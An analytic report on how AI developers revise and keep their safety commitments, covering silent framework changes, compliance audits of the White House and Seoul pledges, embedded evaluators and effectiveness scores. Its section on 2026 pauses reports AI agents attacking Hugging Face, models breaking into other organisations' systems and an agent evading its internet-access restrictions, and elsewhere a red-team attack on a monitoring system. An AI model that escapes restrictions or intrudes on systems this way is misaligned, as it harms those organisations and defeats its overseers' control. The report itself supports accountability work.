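| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

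The strict rate suits a reader who relies on a particular promise and needs to know what happened to it. The lenient rate is more relevant to someone willing to read the new text who only needs to know where to look.

Both rates depend on how finely the tracker divides the text. If a company rewrites one section and mentions the rewrite in a single line, a tracker who finds six commitments in that section may record six unannounced changes. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation counting whole sections instead of individual commitments, and the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent.

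xAI is the only developer that publishes no account of its changes, so it has no rate. This favours xAI, because its four revisions contain 88 material changes. If they all counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Anthropic's account of the changes in version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but left most of them unidentified. On the strict reading, 58 of the 86 material changes count as unannounced, and 27 of those were not announced even in part. Zhu counts the removal of the promise to delete model weights as announced, although the account never mentions deletion, because Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up promises that it could not keep alone. The removal of the rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute is partly announced, because Anthropic gave the schedule for its new Risk Reports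 but did not say that it had dropped the rule. Anthropic said nothing about removing its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

An earlier silent change weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this, for models that needed its next level of safeguards, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu didn't find the replacement mentioned in the changelog. Version 2.2 still required a pause in some situations, so the retreat was partial, but it came 16 months before the one that attracted attention.

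OpenAI listed twelve changes when it replaced the beta version of its framework. The list omits a new footnote under which models derived from a less dangerous one will ordinarily need no extra safeguards. It also doesn't mention that a promise to keep enabling "external research and government access" became discretionary.

### Which way the changes go

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened, removed or moved the commitment. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when Zhu leaves out each developer in turn, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Excluding edits that strengthen a commitment in some ways and weaken it in others gives 70 percent, so the result also doesn't depend much on the rule for handling those edits.

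The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of loosening changes would fall to 48 percent. That would overstate how much companies strengthened their frameworks, because Zhu counts any promise from "must" down to "may", and some additions probably oblige a company to do very little. Still, the 75 percent describes only changes to existing promises, and a framework can lose some of those while gaining others.

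Companies were also less likely to announce weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings went unannounced (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). In Google DeepMind's move to version 3.0, all 17 weakenings and four of the seven strengthenings went unannounced.

On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30, because companies were about as likely to say nothing at all about a weakening as about a strengthening. The difference comes from partly announced changes, in which a company mentioned the subject without saying which way the rule had moved. These were more common when the company had loosened the rule.

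Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where specialisation kept people from seeing the whole picture. Staff who write a changelog may record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less complete about weakenings. The other explanation is that organisations present themselves to outsiders more favourably than their conduct justifies, which would explain that difference. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the difference could also have an innocent cause, since people who have built a new safeguard naturally want to write about it.

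### What a redline adds

A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Only Anthropic publishes them. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

Zhu traced one redlined revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The revision made five material changes, four of which loosened a commitment. The redline marks all five, but a reader with only the changelog and the version history would have missed two on the strict reading. One concerned how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and the other affected which internal models those reports must cover.

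The redline closes the gap partly by definition, because it marks every edit. The reader still has to work out which edits matter. Six of the 15 marked passages were editorial, and Anthropic published nothing that gives the direction of the two changes the other accounts missed. Sorting the edits is manageable with five material changes but would take much longer with 86.

The evidence for other kinds of account is weaker. The strict rate was 70 percent for companies that described their changes in prose and 61 percent for those that published itemised lists, but with only eight revisions, that difference could be due to chance. Zhu suggests that longer lists help, comparing Microsoft's six items (86 percent unannounced) with OpenAI's twelve (57 percent). But Microsoft made 21 material changes and OpenAI made 42, so both published two items for every seven changes. Across all eight revisions,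 the number of items per change has almost no relationship with the strict rate.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu alone wrote the rules for marking changes and settled disputed cases, and no other person marked the texts independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and repeated the marking as a check. Claude therefore helped judge its own developer, whose revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published every mark with the passages behind it, which lets others check for bias.

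Two further Claude models marked a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the published marks on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material. On whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or made it without announcing it, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreements were over whether a change had been announced or partly announced.

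Zhu's own marks also changed after the repeat codings, when Zhu reread 249 disputed rows and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. This lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent.

Every set of marks shows companies mostly loosening existing promises, so the direction of change is the firmest result. The finding that companies say less about changes that weaken their promises is less certain, because it depends on the distinction coders found hardest to make. It is also unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high, because nobody has calculated the same rates for standards in fields such as banking or aviation.

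### What a revision notice has to contain

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a company to publish a justification after it makes a "material modification" to its framework. The act doesn't define that term or require the justification to list the changes. A company that redacts part of its framework must describe and justify the redaction as far as security and similar concerns allow, but it has no such duty for a sentence it deletes.

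The European code goes a little further with its changelog, but the public may see much less than the European AI Office does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to publishing only summarised versions of their frameworks "as necessary".

A company can satisfy either rule with a general statement such as "We have sharpened our capability levels to reflect current research", which gives a reason and loosely describes how the text changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Meta has already disclosed an unflattering change this way, writing in its 2026 changelog that the measure for its high-risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

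A company could easily list every change between versions, since it has both texts and knows what it edited. The list would also make omissions easier to challenge. A company can leave a change out of a general justification without saying anything false, but if it leaves one out of a list it calls complete, it has made a false statement. California already prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

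Under the proposal, the company would still make the first judgment about what is material, so regulators would need a definition like Zhu's six dimensions. Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but a redline doesn't give the direction of each change, so companies should also have to publish a list that does. Like fines, the duty could also encourage vaguer promises, because companies would have less to report when they loosened them.

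To check a list of changes, readers also need the old text. SB 53's publication rules don't require companies to keep superseded versions online, so outside archives would still matter. In Europe, the AI Office receives every update, and Zhu points out that it could calculate each signatory's silent revision rate without a new law.

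## Checking whether signatories did what they promised

An auditor who has saved the right version of a promise can compare it with what the signatory did. This shows only whether the signatory kept the promise, not whether the promise changed anything.

### A procedure for checking

The reviewer first turns the promise into yes-or-no questions, called indicators. For example, the White House Accord signatories agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, which gives three questions. Has the company signed a contract with a separate organisation? Does the contract cover the safety of its models? Did it sign by 31 December? Each question has to come from the text of the promise. Asking whether the auditor published its findings would test a stronger promise than the one the companies made.

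The next step is to set a cut-off date, after which no new evidence counts. Without one, the company checked last has the most time to comply. A common date can still be unfair to companies that joined late. In the main study of the 2023 White House commitments, the first seven companies had 17 months between joining and the cut-off, while Apple had only five.

The auditor should also decide which kinds of evidence to accept before examining any. Company documents are easy to collect, but an auditor who relies on them alone has to take each company's word. Press reports, court filings and regulators' records can expose breaches that a company would rather hide, though they cover well-known companies far more thoroughly than obscure ones.

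The company then gets a chance to reply. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scorecard of what AI developers disclose, asks each developer to submit its own report. Most did in 2025, but the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. Even evasive replies can be useful. For *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic asked Google about an update to its Deep Think system. Google first answered that its evaluations of an earlier model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after that, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

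Finally, the auditor records a verdict for each indicator. Two verdicts are not enough.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Done | Accepted evidence shows that the company did it |
| Not done | Accepted evidence shows that it didn't, or it promised to publish something and hasn't |
| Cannot be determined | No accepted evidence points either way |
| Not yet due | The deadline is after the cut-off date |
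| Does not apply | The company doesn't do the kind of work the promise covers |

A lack of public evidence means different things for different promises. If a company promised to publish a report and nobody can find one, it has broken its promise. If it promised to guard against spies on its staff and has published nothing about its safeguards, it may have an excellent programme or none.

Counting unknowns separately from failures gives a range instead of a single score. Suppose a company has 30 indicators, of which 15 are met, 5 are not met and 10 cannot be determined. The company has met between 15 and 25 of them, or 50 to 83 percent. A checker who counts every unknown as a failure would report only 50 percent.

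### Sixteen companies and the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that accepted the White House commitments on 30 indicators. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments and set a cut-off of 31 December 2024. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. They didn't accept journalism, leaks or outside analysis, because they thought companies should control their own scores by deciding what to disclose.

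Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreeing on a quarter is a lot for questions with only two possible answers, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers mostly blame the vague wording of the commitments.

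OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The published paper's abstract gives the average as 54 percent, but its body gives 53.3, and earlier drafts gave 52 and 53.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. This commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. Eleven earned none and no company earned all three, so the total is at most 10 points, or 21 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and if Amazon and Google earned one each, the total is 8 points, or 17 percent.

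The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies got full marks because they don't make models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84 percent, including a zero for Apple. A "does not apply" verdict for the companies without such models would have kept them from raising the average.

Some points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got one for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive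 step and did not subtract points for contrary conduct, so a company could score well on a promise it was also undermining.

The researchers were stricter with companies' own claims of success. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the commitment was to share it with other companies and governments, so the researchers gave it no point. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. A company that judges its own work will tend to choose the easiest reading of each promise, and that reading can determine whether it appears to have kept the promise.

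### What public evidence misses

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero in their study can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Their 54 percent figure therefore measures documented compliance. Actual compliance could be much higher. It could also be lower, because a company that falsely claimed to have done something would still have earned the point.

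The ranking has the same problem. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Members may take the commitments more seriously, or they may just have larger teams writing model cards and blog posts. Asking companies directly would help separate the two explanations. MIT Technology Review did so in 2024, and six of the first seven signatories replied, but their answers were short and nobody had checked them.

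Security is especially hard to score. If a company explains exactly how it guards its model weights, thieves also learn what they have to get past, but if it writes only "we have strong controls", readers have nothing to check. Even a detailed description wouldn't show that the controls work, because testing them requires someone who is allowed to attack them.

But companies can disclose more than most do. Anthropic stated that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described restricted research environments, without obviously making theft easier. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others can't easily argue that they had to say nothing for security reasons. The existence of a programme, the date of its last outside test and the name of the tester are all fairly safe to publish.

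To check the rest, outsiders depend on someone with access. An independent tester can examine the controls and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Reading OpenAI's public documents would not have revealed them.

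Courts can go further because they can order a company to hand over records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's Attorney General described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the evidence could show whether OpenAI kept some of the promises now listed as "cannot be determined".

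### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. This promise is very easy to check because it specifies a document and a date, and a company without a published framework has not complied.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise and gave six of those an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sums up the results as six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

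The best grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic, so even the companies that had done everything they promised got mediocre marks. The Midas Project graded quality as well as compliance, and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The count of six, four and six is a better measure of compliance alone than the letter grades.

xAI shows how much the verdict can depend on the indicator. It published a draft by the deadline, but Model Republic describes the draft as mostly placeholders, and xAI didn't publish a fuller version until August 2025. If the question is whether xAI had published a document called a framework, the answer is yes. But the companies had also agreed to release details of their thresholds before the summit, as the law firm Freshfields notes in its summary of the commitments, and a page of placeholders doesn't do that. "Six months late"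 is the fairer verdict.

Compliance improved only a little afterwards. The table combines METR's December 2025 count of twelve published frameworks with the running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Published a framework | Published another kind of document | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
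| Four later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, Minimax |

Only Nvidia has moved into the first column since METR compiled an earlier version of the list, which already included xAI's draft. Six companies received F grades, and they are probably the six original signatories in the other two columns.

Some companies have a better excuse than others for not publishing a framework. Inflection may no longer build models that need one, since most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral has less of an excuse because it still develops large models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it last of the companies it assessed. Mistral has also signed the European code of practice, so European officials may have seen a framework that the public hasn't. That would help regulators, but it wouldn't fulfill Mistral's Seoul promise to publish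 one.

No government punished any of these companies for missing the deadline. The UK and South Korean governments added more signatories to their official page three days before the summit, and left it to small non-profits to record who had complied.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators a place inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company had defined "employee-level access", but an auditor could assess it by checking whether the evaluators have company computers and office space, can see what a comparable internal team sees, can talk to staff freely, and can publish without the company's permission.

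Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly criticise these redactions without revealing the redacted content.

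This largely meets the pledge for METR, but SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has a narrower assignment and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It probably made little use of the new access for the first review, which appeared only five days after the announcement.

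OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the researchers responsible. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

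The terms are clearest for Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to what its questions require. Those questions include whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

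Apollo will publish two reports, under terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but it can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

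Under that last rule, if an employee tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning and no document backs this up, OpenAI decides whether readers learn what the employee said. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, readers learn only that it declined to confirm something. That is still much better than a secret veto, and the rule does protect OpenAI against errors and gossip.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) similarly found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. On the indicators above, they are right about access, since an assessor who sees only what one evaluation needs sees less of the company than an employee does. OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting with limited access, because giving outsiders broad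 access is a security risk. METR itself disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models. OpenAI also calls this a first phase, so it seems fairest to say that by December 2026 it had started but not finished doing what Altman promised.

ITPro reports that OpenAI wrote that the programme's assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord". Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and worries that the company is replacing a strong promise with a weaker one. An auditor should record the two commitments separately, because having an outside evaluator, as the Accord requires, doesn't fulfil a promise of employee-level access.

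### The Accord's first deadlines

The signatories and the Trump administration set the Accord's first deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, CNA reports. The table shows the position on that date.

| Promise | Deadline | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-level access | None | Done for METR, with some exclusions |
| OpenAI: the same | None | Begun, with narrower access |
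| Accord: form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Accord: announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Accord: have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Accord: board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The new promises vary in strength. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor but said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet. The only public announcement promised in the administration's statement is about the process for internal controls. In January, outsiders can look for that announcement from each of the six companies, but they may have to ask who the auditors are.

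It is also unclear whether an existing arrangement counts. OpenAI could name METR, which is already examining its monitoring, as its external auditor, and it would have a good argument because the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". But METR's project covers one training run for a limited time, which is much narrower than checking whether all of a company's controls work, and nobody has the job of deciding whether it qualifies.

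### Pauses that no promise clearly required

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Within two months, two of the four companies had paused some of their work.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions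 on its internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped most other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Anthropic's published policy doesn't seem to have required its pause. The company's promises to delay depended on its rivals' progress and safeguards, not on accidents during testing. It said it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but didn't commit to doing so. California's act requires companies to report serious incidents, but not to stop work after them.

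OpenAI's case is less clear. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and announced on 1 September that it had. The August pauses fell between these dates. If being unable to rule out the Critical level triggered the clause, OpenAI may have had to stop until it had specified the safeguards. If the clause applied only after a firm finding, the August pauses were voluntary. The September pause came after the finding, but OpenAI gave the agent's escape as the reason and set its own condition for resuming. The verdict on whether the framework required any of these pauses therefore has to be "cannot be determined".

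The written promises were a poor basis for predicting these pauses. The companies' pause clauses mostly depended on a model's capabilities, but the companies actually paused after something a model had done. Anyone who concluded from the weakened wording in July that neither company would pause would also have been wrong. Relying on the Seoul promises would have led to the opposite error, because six companies firmly promised to publish a framework by a set date but didn't publish one.

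The pauses are still weak evidence that companies will stop when it matters most. They lasted weeks, and the companies chose their scope and the terms on which work resumed. The attack on Hugging Face had also become public before OpenAI paused, so OpenAI had reason to protect its reputation as well as fix its systems. An outsider can't tell from these pauses how either company would respond to a dangerous test result that only its own staff had seen, which is the situation the old promises to pause were written for.

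## Estimating what a commitment changed

A company can keep a promise without changing anything it does. If a developer already publishes a safety report with every new model and then promises to do so, an auditor will find full compliance, but readers will get only the reports they would have got anyway. Companies can also act without a promise. Anthropic paused some of its work in 2026 although its policy didn't seem to require it, so a pause by a company with a pause clause doesn't prove that the clause caused it.

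The effect of a commitment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so evaluators have to estimate it.

Even a promise that changes conduct may not solve the problem it addresses. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its members fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

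### Shallow promises are easy to keep

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars argued that states usually comply with treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They concluded that consultation and practical help improve compliance more than penalties do. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that this conclusion doesn't follow, because states tend to sign treaties they can easily keep.

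They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and at fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The numbers are about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier music.

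Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because, as depth increases, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In one numerical example, two countries would each set tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

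Several well-known treaties are shallow by this measure. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of American land-based missile launchers at the existing level and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. The second allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also cite economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol originally required polluters to cut ozone-depleting chemicals only as much as they were already prepared to. Most of those cuts came before governments ratified the protocol, though some companies may have made them because they expected it. By contrast, governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers over time, and they also made violations easier to punish.

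The AI record fits this argument fairly well. All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments joined an information-sharing forum, which required little of them. The promise to stop work on a dangerous model was much more demanding, and Anthropic dropped it. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, so they are more likely to remove a demanding promise than to break it, which keeps the rate of compliance high.

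### How agreements can change behaviour without punishment

Downs and colleagues were answering an article that Chayes and Chayes wrote three years earlier, but that article already contains a good reply to them. Chayes and Chayes think that states gradually change their behaviour, and what they expect of one another, after joining an agreement.

Decisions take time and staff, so an organisation that has adopted a rule usually follows it instead of weighing the costs and benefits again each time. An official who wants to break the rule has to persuade everyone else. Chayes and Chayes argue that states also sometimes discover what their interests are while working out a negotiating position. Before the talks on the ozone layer, for example, the American position had to pass through the departments of State, Commerce and Energy, the environmental and space agencies, and several White House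 offices.

These scholars also blame many violations on unclear wording or a lack of capacity, which technical and financial help can fix.

Something similar could happen inside an AI company. A developer that hires testers to fulfil an easy pledge then has people who know how to run the tests and will object if a manager wants to skip them. That makes a stricter promise easier to make a few years later. An evaluation in the first year would miss this effect, which would be hard to prove even later.

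Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure states' general compliance. They ask how one would count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat a tendency to comply as a useful assumption rather than a finding. I think Downs and colleagues are the better guide for someone reading a compliance score, because one can at least roughly estimate depth. The argument about learning matters more to someone deciding whether a weak text is worth signing.

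### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz (1999) combined these questions into one number in a working paper, which they published the next year as *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000):

E = (A − N) / (O − N)

A is the actual result, N is the result without the agreement, and O is the best result the parties could have achieved collectively. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything it could have.

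Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to acid rain in Europe. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its signatories to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Emissions across the region, including countries that hadn't signed, fell by 49 percent. They estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41 percent without the agreement, already more than the protocol required, and that the best collective result was a cut of 62 percent. The score is therefore (49 − 41) / (62 − 41), or about 0.38. They report 0.39, presumably from unrounded figures.

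To estimate N, researchers in ten countries interviewed policy experts from government, environmental groups and universities. Helm and Sprinz averaged these estimates with those of a long-standing specialist. They then calculated O by asking how far each country would cut its emissions if it counted the damage those emissions did abroad as well as at home.

The political scientist Oran Young objected to both estimates. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal set out his objections and replied to them in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003).

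Helm and Sprinz define N, in theory, as the outcome when each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. Young pointed out that there may be several such outcomes, so N may not be a single number. Hovi and colleagues accept this. Young also argued that the method assumes countries wouldn't cooperate at all without the agreement, which would make N too low and the agreement look too effective. Hovi and colleagues answer that the experts knew how much countries were already cooperating. Finally, Young objected that the theory leaves out economic and technological change. They agree, but say that no other method includes everything either.

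He called O an "essentially contested concept". An economist might set it where the cost of one more cut equals the benefit, while an ecologist might prefer the level below which pollution does no serious harm. The score covers only one kind of result, so it could be high for an agreement whose side effects do more harm than good. Young also objected that A counts visible conduct and leaves out learning, which Chayes and Chayes emphasise.

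Hovi and colleagues think the score is still useful for comparisons. If an estimate of N is wrong by about the same amount before and after a rule change, the score can still show whether the change helped. They also suggest using a range of estimates for N instead of a single figure. They warn against using an agreement's official target as O. Governments rarely accept targets they can't or won't meet, so a modest target would make a weak agreement look highly effective.

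### Scoring days of access

The executive order of June 2026 shows how much the score depends on its inputs. The inputs here are measured in days of early government access to a new model. In most rows below, A is the order's maximum of 30 days, and the May draft's 90 days are a proxy for O. The values of N are invented.

| Assumption | A | N | O | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the order, developers would have given no access | 30 | 0 | 90 | 0.33 |
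| They would have given 14 days anyway | 30 | 14 | 90 | 0.21 |
| They would have given 14 days but now give only 10 | 10 | 14 | 90 | −0.05 |
| They would have given 14 days, and the best period is 45 days | 30 | 14 | 45 | 0.52 |
| They would have given 14 days, and the best period is 30 days | 30 | 14 | 30 | 1.00 |

Helm and Sprinz define the score as running from 0 to 1, so the negative value is outside their range. It would mean that the government had less access than it would have had without the order. This could happen if developers replaced longer informal arrangements with a short official one.

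None of these inputs is reliable. Thirty days is only a maximum, and it is unclear when the period ends. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order doesn't define the "other trusted partners" whose access ends the period. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell how many days developers actually give.

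The number of testing days is also only a proxy for safety. Ten days of testing by a full team with an unrestricted model could reveal more than 30 days by two testers with a limited connection, and testing improves safety only if the developer fixes what the testers find.

The figure of 90 came from a draft, and nobody showed that it was the best period. The last row uses the order's own maximum as the ideal and so gives the order a perfect score, which is the mistake Hovi and colleagues warn about. Using 90 gives the order a lower score, but that number also came from officials who had to consider what industry would accept.

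The score becomes more sensitive to small changes in access as the gap between N and O narrows, because each extra day of access adds 1/(O − N) to it. If N is 14, an extra day adds about 0.01 when O is 90 but 0.06 when O is 30.

### Estimating the result without the commitment

The simplest estimate of N is what companies did before they signed. For government access, N is almost certainly above zero. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024, and the other three companies signed up that month, before the order. The article doesn't give the number of days of access the center got.

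Conduct before an agreement may still be a response to it. The three companies signed their May agreements a day after news reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. If they signed to prevent stricter rules, counting those agreements as part of N would understate the effect of the planned order.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is a fuller example, with real numbers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so at most 13 of the 16 original signatories could publish their first one because of the pledge. By December 2025, 10 of the 16 had published one. Suppose the best result was for all 16 to publish. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions at signing or the trend up to then as a crude baseline.

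- If nothing more would have happened without the pledge, N is 3, and E is (10 − 3) / (16 − 3), or 0.54.
- If companies would have continued at the earlier pace, N is about 10. Three of them published frameworks in the eight months before Seoul, which at the same rate means about seven more in the next nineteen months. E is then zero.

Three frameworks are too few to establish a trend, so the second result doesn't show that the pledge failed, only that the rise from three to ten isn't enough to show that it worked. Both calculations also use the pledge's target as O and don't measure the quality of the frameworks.

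Comparing signatories with companies that didn't sign can help separate the pledge's effect from industry-wide changes. But companies choose whether to sign, and those already planning to publish a framework have the least reason to refuse. A comparison group is also hard to find. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese developers made a similar pledge of their own, and that the draft European code called for frameworks too. Nine Seoul signatories had also signed the White House commitments, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), so a change in their conduct could come from either pledge.

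*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024, so at least one had written its framework without having signed at Seoul. Several signatories, meanwhile, still hadn't published one. Signing was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for publishing a framework, though it could still have made publication more likely.

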